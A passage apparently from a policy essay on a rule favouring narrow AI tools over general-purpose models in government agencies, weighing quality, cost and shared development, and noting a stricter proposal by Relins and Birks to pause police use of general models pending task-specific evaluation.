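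The rule should also allow for differences in quality and cost. A narrow tool may be viable but much worse than a general one, as with contest programming, and an agency that chose it would give the public a worse service in exchange for easier testing. Prompting a general model also costs almost nothing, while a purpose-built system needs data and engineers. Agencies with the same problem could share that expense, since a tool that reads one police force's handwritten forms should need little change to read another's.

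The line between narrow and general does not have to be exact under this rule, because an agency that misjudges a tool wastes some money or fills in an unnecessary form but faces no criminal penalty. The rule would do little to stop AGI, because developers have many other customers. But it would give companies that build narrow tools steady orders, and it would give agencies evidence about how often they really need a general model. Relins and Birks also want police forces to stop using general-purpose models operationally until researchers have evaluated them for specific police tasks. That proposal is much stricter, and agencies could reject it and still adopt the preference for narrow tools.
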